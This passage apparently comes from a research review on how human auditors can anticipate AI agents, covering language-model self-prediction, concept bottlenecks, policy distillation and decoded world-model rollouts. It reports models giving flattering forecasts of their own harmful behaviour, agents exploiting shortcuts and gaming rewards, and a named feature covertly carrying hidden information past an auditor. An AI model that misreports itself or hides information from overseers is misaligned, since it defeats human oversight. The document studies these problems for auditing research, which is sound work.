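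In a related study, ten people acted out the same scripts and 25 others predicted what they would do. The human predictors did better than ROTE when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE did better on some repetitive patterns, such as going up and down or tracing an L, although people did better on a clockwise patrol. Penalties such as Saanum and colleagues' LZ4 version favour repetition, so they may produce a kind of regularity that programs predict better than people do.

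Two agents can also look alike while following different rules. Two of the scripted agents circle the edge of the grid, but one of them leaves the edge to avoid coloured blocks. Someone who mistook that agent for the other would predict most of its moves correctly but fail to anticipate the detours.

People can sometimes recognise an agent's personality even if they can't predict its next action. Hong (2026), in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, trained one policy to control many video-game characters, each with a personality set by a short text. The training encouraged behaviour that let a neural network identify each character's text. Thirty people then read lists of a character's actions and chose which of two descriptions it matched. They were right in 612 of 900 cases (68%), compared with 50% for guessing.

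Accuracy varied widely between characters. At least 80% of people chose correctly for 15 of the 30 lists, but fewer than 40% did for five of them. Hong suspects that the lists left out too much detail, such as where and when each action took place. That is plausible, but the study did not test it by showing people fuller records.

### Language models that predict their own answers

Unlike in the robot studies, researchers working with language models can train a model to predict its own answers, train a second model on the same record, and see which better predicts the first model's answers. The second model is like an observer who has studied the first one closely.

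Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about small details of answers they had not yet given. A model might have to predict the second character of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of prompts.

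Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%), so the advantage in self-prediction did not come from one model being better at the task. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama improved little after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's 48.5%.

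Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no further questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then picks out the detail it was asked about.

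This would also explain why the advantage disappeared on some tasks. The models could not beat a simple baseline at predicting how long an answer would be or what they would name the main character of a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

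Later studies disagree about how far a model's advantage in predicting its own behaviour extends. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the advantage with a different method. Outside models predicted a model's behaviour better when given its own explanations than when given explanations from other models, even stronger models. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no advantage when models predicted how a change to the prompt would affect their behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 attempts when its inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict such effects on themselves and on each other, and the outsider did as well as the model itself. Just by reading the transcript, Claude Opus 4.8 did about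 as well as models trained on their own behaviour, and three tools for inspecting a model's internal activity did not improve Claude's predictions.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied broader habits, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure from a user. They measured these rates across nine evaluations and twelve model configurations, then checked how well different predictions correlated with them, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the prediction was useless.

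| What the prediction of a model's behaviour came from | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own forecast, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own forecast, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model's own forecast, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast for AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
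| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' forecasts seem to have described how AI assistants generally behave, with little specific to the models themselves. The forecasts were also flattering, in that when a high rate would be harmful, the models forecast a rate for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that would reconcile their result with Binder and colleagues'. A model computes its next word in a single pass through the network, so training can connect a question about that word to the computation. But no single pass represents how often the model gives in to users over hundreds of conversations. Most of the evidence fits this explanation, because models have an advantage with short answers but little or none with the general tendencies that matter to an auditor.

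### Self-prediction and latent dynamics models

Binder and colleagues found that Llama predicted its own answers much better than a more capable model did, even though that model had been trained on thousands of examples. Behaviour can therefore be fairly predictable to the system that produces it but much less so to an observer, which closely parallels the problem with self-predictable policies. The observer in this experiment was a neural network, however, and the gap could be larger or smaller for people.

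The advantage may also have a similar source. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but adds that the results do not show any explicit awareness of its own processing. A latent dynamics model likewise makes its predictions using features that the agent itself learned.

However, RPC's latent dynamics model is given the agent's action, whereas a language model that predicts itself has to predict its own choice. RPC's agents could also keep acting on their own predictions when observations were missing, but the language models failed to predict themselves when the answers were longer.

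A language model's forecast is also easier for people to use than a predicted latent state. The forecast is an answer in ordinary words to a question that a researcher chose, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the prompt.

Binder and colleagues wanted training to improve the predictions without changing the behaviour, whereas the penalty in RPC is meant to make behaviour easier to predict. Binder's team worried that training might make a model's answers more uniform and so easier for anyone to guess. They repeated the analysis on prompts chosen so that the answers were about as varied as before training, and the advantage remained.

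Blandfort and Pawar encountered a related problem when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training changed how the models behaved, so their self-descriptions partly matched their behaviour before training. RPC's joint training keeps the agent's own predictions up to date, but outside observers still have to update their predictions after every change.

### What people infer from a few answers

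People usually have to judge a language model from a small sample of its work. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from such a sample. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

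For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did change their estimates, they followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model, could learn. BERT predicted that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another question, and a right answer a 32% chance. People might take a wrong answer to an easy question as a sign that a model would fail a hard one, but learn little from a right answer to the easy one.

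These inferences are reasonable for judging a person but can fail for a language model. Llama 2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity, then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question. In both cases, seeing the correct answer to the first question made people more confident that the model would get the second one right.

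The researchers used BERT in place of people to score eight language models on how well their performance matched what people would expect. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, scoring 0.569 compared with 0.466 for the small model Alpaca. It came last when the score represented a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure it was right. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can mislead people more when mistakes are serious, but the scores at that setting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. Their low overall level is more worrying, because a score of about 0.38 there means that BERT gave the models a slightly over 60% chance of being right on questions they got wrong. All eight models are now old, and their particular mistakes are a poor guide to those of current models.

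People have similar problems when they forecast behaviour directly. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions with 61.4% accuracy. When a follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, they were right only 36% of the time. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 but barely improved their overall accuracy, a pattern also seen with HERB.

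Telling people about a model's typical mistakes has mixed effects on how well they predict its failures. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found that such lessons improved people's predictions in some subjects, including sociology and elementary mathematics, but made them worse in four others. In one topic, the number of questions people expected the model to fail on fell from 16 before the lesson to 3 afterwards. In machine learning, the number they expected it to answer correctly fell from 7 to 2.

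What people expect of an agent also affects how they judge their experience with it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with a language model after reading a page that described its abilities accurately, overstated them or understated them. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted how their impression of it changed, but how well they did on the tasks did not. The study measured impressions rather than forecasts, but it gives a reason to doubt that people will correct a mistaken view of an agent just by using it.

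When people know little about an agent, they seem to expect it to do what they would do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) paid people to make economic choices involving risk, delay, fairness and strategy, and to predict what an AI system would choose on a person's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. People who made different choices also made correspondingly different predictions about the AI. The untaught participants who expected a robot arm to reach naturally may have made the same kind of mistake. If so, people will at first be surprised by an agent that solves a problem in a non-human way, even if it does so consistently, and different people may be surprised by different things.

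## Features that both the agent and people can use

People would find an agent easier to anticipate if it based its choices on features they also use, such as speed or the distance to a wall. RPC's training objective doesn't favour such features, so if an agent uses them, they must have come from its environment or its designers. Alternatively, people could learn the features the agent uses.

### Whether shared features arise unaided

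Some researchers expect any capable learner to arrive at roughly the concepts people have. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that only a small part of a system's detail affects anything far away. A gas has a vast number of moving molecules, but for most purposes its temperature is enough. According to the hypothesis, summaries like this are the concepts people use, and a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. If so, a delivery robot that had never seen a human label would still learn to represent doors, parcels and people.

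Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved which conditions guarantee such an overlap. Two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and give them the same probabilities. Each learner has a hidden variable that explains whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if either X₁ or X₂ alone is also enough to work it out. They proved that Alice can be sure Bob's variable determines hers, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

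Suppose two cameras film opposite sides of a parcel, and the two views have nothing in common except the parcel's colour. Colour is a natural latent because it accounts for everything the views share and either view alone reveals it. Anyone whose model explains why the views match must have something in it that determines the colour, even if they have no word for it. Which side has more scratches is not a natural latent, because neither camera sees both sides. Now suppose Alice and Bob each choose a variable that explains the match. Bob could choose either camera's whole view, so his variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if each view alone determines hers.

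The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only nearly true, but it offers an auditor limited help. It assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the probability of everything they observe, whereas the people who watched HERB expected movements it did not make. It also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be, so Bob might need a long calculation to get from his variable to Alice's. And an agent with a tight information limit needs only what helps with its task, so it has no reason to keep a variable that explains everything its observations share. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from this mathematical description of them. Only experiments can establish how similar the abstractions are.

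### Measuring the overlap

Most of the experiments compare one neural network with another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks represent things more and more alike as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In a common test, researchers give two networks the same set of items. For each item, they list the ten others that each network places nearest to it. The item's score is the fraction of the ten that appear on both lists, so four shared items give a score of 0.4.

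*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including comparisons with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. Other researchers doubt the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) estimated the scores that randomly matched items would produce and corrected for them. After this correction, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), measures of overall geometry mostly stopped rising with network size, while counts of shared neighbours kept rising. Larger networks were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them.

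Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the highest score among many layers, so the networks may still be converging in their overall geometry. By contrast, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations. Even undisputed agreement about neighbours would be only modestly useful to an auditor, because an agent and a person could agree that two doorways are alike while the agent treats a small difference between them as a reason to turn round.

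Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, compared latent dynamics models, which makes their experiment the closest to self-predictable policies. They paired the same prediction network design with several ready-made image encoders and trained each pair on five simulated tasks, such as finding a way through a maze. When the encoders were transformers, the prediction networks' internal states generally became more alike over ten rounds of training. This similarity usually dropped when training began and then often recovered, so the networks had not simply inherited it from the encoders.

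The features of a model with an older type of encoder, ResNet, never became similar to those of the other models. This model was also the worst at planning in four of the five tasks, so it may not count as a capable learner. But if changing the image encoder can lead to different features for the same task, the features a person uses may well differ too. RPC's features could differ even more, because RPC also trains the encoder and can drop whatever is hard to predict.

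Direct comparisons with human concepts are rarer. One of the better ones examines AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a further prediction from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains share the representation that networks are approaching, whatever makes networks converge should also make them more like brains.

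The AlphaZero result is good evidence that a network can learn human concepts without human teaching, at least in a game that people and machines play by the same rules. But finding a human concept in a network doesn't establish that the agent uses it to make decisions.

### Passing every decision through named quantities

Designers can instead build an agent that decides using only named features. A concept bottleneck is a layer in which every value stands for something people have a word for, such as an object's position, and all later calculations use only those values. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built game-playing agents called SCoBots with two such layers in a row. The first lists the objects on the screen with their properties, and the second calculates relations between them, such as distance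 and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

For this to work, people must provide an object detector, choose the properties and write the functions that calculate the relations. In most of the experiments, a program read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. When the researchers added position errors and made the detector miss objects 5% of the time, agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned about as well on every game except Kangaroo. The vocabulary can't describe some things, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which is not an object with a position. The researchers leave mazes to future work.

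Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games and concluded that SCoBots did at least as well as ordinary deep networks given the same amount of training. Boxing appears to be an exception in their table of scores, with 69.0 for a SCoBot after the researchers removed concepts they thought unnecessary and 90.3 for the ordinary agent. With all its concepts, the SCoBot scored 97.1, so the loss came from removing concepts and not from the bottleneck. Without named relations, the tree versions did worse on six games, because a tree cannot easily work out a distance from two positions.

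The researchers played the part of the human experts themselves, and did not test whether other people could predict what a SCoBot would do.

### The Pong agent that followed the wrong object

The best evidence that readable features help an auditor comes from Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Delfosse and colleagues read a Pong agent's decision tree and found that the agent largely ignored the ball and moved according to the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's.

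This strategy works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. In a sample of 100,000 frames, the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996. The researchers suggest that the paddle was also a more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

To check their reading of the tree, the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents dropped to the level of random play. The deep agents' fault had been hard to spot. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network's choice, had marked the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be playing for sensible reasons. The researchers fixed the SCoBot simply by deleting the opponent from its list of objects, and the resulting agent could play with the paddle visible or hidden.

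Watching ordinary games would hardly have exposed the problem. The two heights have a correlation of 0.996, so a spectator who thought the agent was following the ball would have predicted most of its moves correctly. The hospital robot that changes sides when its battery runs low creates the same difficulty. The tree helped because it showed the auditors which condition to change. A penalty for surprise might not remove a shortcut like this and could even encourage it, since a steady paddle is easier to predict than a flickering ball.

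A feature's name can be accurate and still mislead people about how the agent uses the feature. The tree correctly referred to the opponent's paddle, and a reader might have inferred that the agent was anticipating the opponent's tactics. The test with the hidden paddle suggests that the agent was using the paddle as a substitute for the ball. Named features can also mislead people who use them to write rewards. In the skiing game, the researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

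A named feature can also carry information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose designers train a robot's encoder and policy together, and require one coordinate to match the distance to the nearest wall to within a centimetre. The encoder could store the battery level in the millimetres, and the policy could learn to use it. The coordinate would still meet the accuracy requirement, but an auditor who read it only as a distance couldn't explain why the robot keeps left at 1.204 metres and right at 1.207.

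SCoBots are less exposed to this kind of leak because their object detector doesn't learn from the game's reward, so training the policy can't make the detector encode hidden information in its output. They also leave out a side channel that an earlier concept-bottleneck agent could use to pass unnamed information to the part that chooses actions. Both precautions limit what the agent can learn, since it can't make up for a feature that the task requires but its designers forgot to name.

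### Latent states with physical meanings

Robots and cars can be described using physical quantities that people already understand, such as position, angle and velocity. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) trains a latent dynamics model in which some coordinates stand for such quantities. The model predicts how these change using equations of motion whose form the designers already know, so it only has to learn the unknown constants, such as a mass or a friction coefficient.

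Exact measurements are often unavailable, so the method learns from rough ones. For each image it receives several plausible values of the physical state, such as a noisy sensor might provide. The training penalty is the squared distance between the model's estimate and the average of these values:

‖z_p − μ‖²

where z_p is the physical part of the latent state and μ is the average. If the plausible positions for a cart are 4.2, 4.6 and 5.0 metres, their average is 4.6, and an estimate of 4.9 costs 0.09. The method assumes that the true value lies within a certain interval around the average. On a 10-metre track, an interval of 10% of the range would allow the average to be wrong by up to half a metre. If the sensor always errs in the same direction, the coordinate called "position" may do so too.

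Mao and colleagues tested the method on a pole balanced on a cart, a simulated lunar lander and a small self-driving car. Its long-range predictions were more accurate than those of models that learned from data alone, so making the latent state readable did not make prediction worse. The most reliable version compressed the image first and extracted the physical quantities in a separate step. The researchers warn that information may leak between physical attributes when a single encoder does both.

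These models produce forecasts that people can read, but they don't necessarily explain the agent's decisions. The controller in this framework chooses its actions from the camera image, so an auditor could learn that the car will be half a metre further left in two seconds without learning why. People can still check a forecast in metres against their own expectations, and a safety monitor can use it to step in before a collision. The framework also outputs a predicted image, which is easier to look at but can be less informative, since two similar images may show very different physical states.

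A self-predictable policy could use such a model in its penalty. It would lose reward for unexpected changes in position or speed, which people can see, but it could still ignore dragged chairs and anything else the model has no coordinate for. Mao and colleagues do not train policies this way, and they measure success by errors in prediction and in the recovered quantities, not by how well people anticipate the vehicle.

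### Rewriting a policy as a short program

Designers can also leave the original agent unchanged and train a simpler policy to copy it, a process called distillation. Kohler and colleagues used several versions of this process to produce about 40,000 small policies, including the one for the car in the valley. The most direct version trains the copy on situations the original agent meets. It often fails because the copy's mistakes lead it into situations the original never reached, where it has no examples to follow. A better version, DAgger, lets the copy act and records each situation it reaches, along with what the original agent would have done there. The copy then trains on these examples, and the cycle repeats.

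The original agent supplies the action labels, so people don't have to, but the inputs must be ones that people understand. For Atari games, Kohler and colleagues used lists of objects instead of raw screens.

Small policies almost always performed as well as the original on simple control problems, but on average they did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. Some fairly simple policies could solve Pong, which has 20 input values, but no small policy solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. The number of inputs also best predicted a good policy's running time, which the researchers used as one proxy for how hard the policy is to simulate.

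One advantage of short programs is that an auditor can check them without having to anticipate their behaviour. For example, the auditor can use a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check whether a lunar lander close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. If the solver proves that no such situation exists, the auditor can rule out that failure. Kohler and colleagues found that these checks took much longer for larger neural networks. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to write a set of checks that covers every risk.

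A rule can be hard to understand as a whole even when each part is readable. Suppose a robot chooses each action by using a decision tree to answer seven yes-or-no questions about named quantities. A person can easily follow one decision by making seven comparisons. But the whole tree may contain 127 different questions leading to 128 endings, and a person who wants to know what the robot will never do has to consider all of them. Kohler and colleagues found that a small neural network can be shorter to read in full than a tree, and that no type of policy offered the best compromise on every task.

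### Reading a tree made of unnamed features

In their ReShap study, Qian and colleagues distilled Atari policies into decision trees that use 16 unnamed features. In one example from Ms. Pac-Man, the agent takes action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is below 1.97 and feature 11 is below 20.08. A language model turned this into an English explanation that repeated the three comparisons. The explanation is easy to read, but a player can't learn from it what is happening in the game.

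The trees preserved the original agents' performance well on the Atari games, achieving 98.9% to 102.7% of their returns in Road Runner. They did worse on LunarLander, where the features are physical quantities such as height and speed. One tree chose the same action as the original agent in 78% of situations but achieved only 45.6% of its return. A different readable policy matched the agent in only 73% of situations but achieved almost twice the tree's return. An auditor who used the tree to predict the original agent would mispredict about one action in five and, if the errors were independent, would have a 29% chance of predicting five actions in a row correctly.

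In the study, 50 participants worked out what a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man would choose in four situations and rated how much they trusted it. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension, but they present the answers only as charts and don't state how many were correct. The published questions also don't match the published tree, because they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, while the tree starts by testing feature 13.

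Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that people could anticipate the agent, because it would show that they can compare numbers they are given with thresholds. A person watching the game cannot work out feature 13 from the screen. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the Atari features lack meaning and hope to attach meanings to them in future. Their LunarLander trees would have suited a study of anticipation better, because a participant could estimate a falling lander's speed by looking at it.

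### Teaching people the machine's features

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, took the opposite approach and taught people some of a machine's concepts. Before AlphaZero moves, it examines many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v in its latent space that told them apart:

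v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the latent states after t moves of the preferred continuation and of a worse one. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose coordinates had the smallest total size, which favours directions that use few coordinates. They treated each chosen direction as a candidate concept, and for some candidates they reversed the inequality to capture plans meant to avoid something.

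They then kept only concepts that seemed both teachable and new. To test teachability, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept's direction more accurately than patterns from human games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

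Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in every puzzle. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and planned continuations for these puzzles, without any labels or explanations, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores directly measure how well the grandmasters could anticipate the machine.

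| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, and their combined accuracy nearly doubled. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but a net gain of 11 puzzles spread this way requires a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02 at best.

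The study also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this, but think players of this standard look for such moves anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster chose a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further, where a pawn could drive it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, which justifies a bishop move that looks wasted. Several moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice would lose the game if the pawn had not advanced. Schut and colleagues could not find a simple name for the concept behind this puzzle. The grandmaster went from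 solving none of the concept's four puzzles to solving two of four, so people may be able to use a machine's feature without having a word for it.

The result is encouraging for auditors who can learn from well-chosen examples, but the grandmasters, who were some of the best chess players in the world, still missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time after the lesson. They also shared AlphaZero's goal of winning the game, so they could analyse a surprising move until they understood why it was good. People watching a self-predictable policy may not be able to do this. If a hospital robot changes sides at 40% battery because that suits its latent state, there may be no such reason to find, and people would have to memorise the rule.

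## Showing people the future the agent imagines

A self-predictable policy comes with a model that predicts its future, so an auditor could inspect those predictions before the agent acts. Each prediction is a list of latent coordinates, which a decoder can turn into a picture. If the pictures were accurate, people could watch a short video of what the agent is about to do and compare it with what they expected, without having to learn the agent's features as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's.

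### How a decoded rollout works

A decoded rollout starts from the present observation, s₀, which the encoder turns into a latent state. The policy π chooses an action for that state, and the latent dynamics model predicts the next state from the two. Repeating these two steps extends the forecast without any new observations, and a decoder D draws each state:

z₀ ~ φ(z | s₀)

a_t ~ π(a | z_t)

z_t+1 ~ m(z′ | z_t, a_t)

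image_t = D(z_t)

The symbol ~ means that the value on its left is a random draw from the distribution on its right. Because of these draws, two films from the same starting point can differ. If a robot passes each pillar on the left or the right at random, a film of it passing four pillars has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the route the robot takes. Twenty films would be more useful than one, because the auditor would see that the side varies.

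The policy has to choose the actions in the imagined future. Researchers often take the actions from a recorded run instead, and check whether the predicted pictures match the recording. This tests how well the model predicts the consequences of actions, but doesn't show which actions the agent will choose. In RPC's missing-observation experiments, the policy did choose the actions, so a video of the predicted states would have shown the forecast the agent was acting on.

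### Adding a decoder to an agent that never had one

RPC never reconstructs its observations, and its training does not require the encoder to keep enough detail to redraw the scene. Anyone who wanted pictures would have to add a decoder, during training or afterwards.

Joint training adds the decoder's error to the agent's own objective, with a weight that sets how much the pictures matter. The encoder and the latent dynamics model therefore learn to keep the information the decoder needs. In RPC this would work directly against the information penalty. The delivery robot at the junction gained a full point by dropping the advertisement from its latent state, but a jointly trained decoder would train the encoder to include it again, because it is part of the image. The auditor would get better pictures, but joint training would have changed the agent being audited.

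In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of this pull. They trained robot-control models on scenes with moving distractors that had no effect on the task, then tried to recover the distractors' positions from the latent states with a linear formula (a linear probe). For a model built on image reconstruction, the probe explained 73% of the variation in those positions, averaged over six tasks. For their own model, LeWAM, which never reconstructs images, it explained none of that variation, but it explained 80% of the variation in the robot and the objects that mattered to the task.

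To add a decoder afterwards, researchers freeze the agent and train a separate network to redraw each observation from its latent state. The agent's behaviour stays exactly the same, but the decoder has to make do with what the encoder kept. If training minimises the squared error of each pixel, the best possible decoder outputs the average of all the images x that could have produced the latent state:

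D*(z) = E[x | z]

Suppose a cleaning robot's latent state omits the furniture. Among the images that share a latent state, a chair is next to the table in 90% and in the doorway in 10%. The best picture shows a nearly solid chair next to the table and a faint one in the doorway, wherever the chair is today. The faint chair is at least a sign of uncertainty. A decoder trained to produce sharp, realistic images might remove that sign by drawing one solid chair.

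### What MuZero's decoder drew

MuZero, published in 2020, plays board games and video games by using a latent dynamics model to explore a tree of possible futures before each move. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that this model learns to predict rewards, the value of each position and the agent's own choices, but not observations. Like RPC, MuZero therefore produces no images of these futures unless someone adds a decoder.

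Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder jointly with the agent on five games. From each recorded position, the model predicted five steps ahead using the recorded actions, and the decoder was trained to reconstruct the observation at every step. To make this work on the Atari games, the researchers gave the decoder's error 25 times as much weight as in the board games and added a penalty that pulled predicted latent states towards the ones the encoder later produced.

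| Game | Score with decoder | Score without | Main faults in the decoded pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9 × 9 board) | 1,089 | 1,000 | Stones blur by 20 steps ahead |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 1,049 | 1,000 | Some faint stones in the wrong places |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 | Ball missing, paddle and bricks can blur |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 | Pacman and the ghosts blur |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 | Ball blurred |

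The board-game scores are Elo ratings, set so that the agent without a decoder scores 1,000. The Atari scores are average returns. Adding the decoder had no consistent effect on play.

Errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, and they grew faster in the Atari games than in Go and Gomoku. Five steps ahead, the decoded Atari pictures still followed the real game, but predictions that ran from the first frame to the end drifted away from it. In the board games, even these long predictions stayed close. The model was trained to predict at most five steps ahead, which may explain part of the drift. The board games were also easier to decode, because their observations are grids of marked squares rather than screen images.

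MuZero played well despite these errors. It restarts its search from a new observation before every move, so a bad prediction 20 steps ahead soon becomes irrelevant. It also averages value estimates over many predicted states, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out. These safeguards were not enough in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where scores fell once the search for each move ran to thousands of simulated steps.

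Good play is therefore no evidence that an agent's decoded pictures are accurate. Guei and colleagues varied the decoder's weight in Breakout and found that the lower settings gave mostly incorrect pictures, while the scores showed no trend. The highest score, 384, came from an agent with the lowest weight. Nor can an auditor safely infer that an agent ignores an object because the pictures leave it out. The Pong agent in Delfosse and colleagues' study did ignore the ball, but an agent could hardly score 359 in Breakout without tracking it. The ball is probably missing from the decoded Breakout pictures because it is tiny. An object that covers four pixels of a 96-by-96 image makes up 0.04% of it, so leaving it out barely increases the decoder's error.

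The pictures were also worse in unfamiliar situations. When Guei and colleagues tested positions from the start of training that the finished agent no longer reached, the decoder drew stones that were not there and left out bricks, ghosts and the ball. Jinke He and colleagues similarly found that MuZero's predictions of reward became less accurate as the way of playing differed more from the agent's own. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem by favouring moves the agent would probably make anyway. That does not help auditors, who often have good reason to ask what would happen after an unusual move.

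Decoding MuZero's search tree mostly shows people futures that the agent will not choose, including some that are impossible. In one Gomoku tree, the model placed a stone on an occupied point and continued playing after Black had won. White then completed five in a row, but the model still estimated that Black had won. The impossible positions came out blurred, which gave some warning. But someone who looked at a single branch without knowing how the search ranked it could still mistake a rejected option for a plan.

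### Telling a bad prediction from a bad picture

When a decoded video turns out to be wrong, the model may have predicted the wrong future, or the decoder may have rendered a correct prediction badly or added details that the latent state never contained. The difference matters because the decoder is the auditor's tool, so its errors are not the agent's.

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) isolates prediction errors by comparing three rows of images. The top row shows what really happened. The middle row shows the same real images after they have been encoded and decoded. The bottom row shows the decoded predictions. The same decoder produces the middle and bottom rows, so a clear difference between them points to an error in the prediction.

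In one of their tests, an agent had to pass through a doorway between two rooms. The re-encoded images matched the real ones almost perfectly. The predictions were accurate for the first five actions, but then the predicted agent got stuck against the dividing wall while the real agent went through the door and reached its goal. A person who trusted the predicted images would have wrongly expected the agent to fail. In a second task, pushing a T-shaped block, the decoded images were much blurrier, so Bansal and colleagues advise using them to judge the block's position but not its fine detail.

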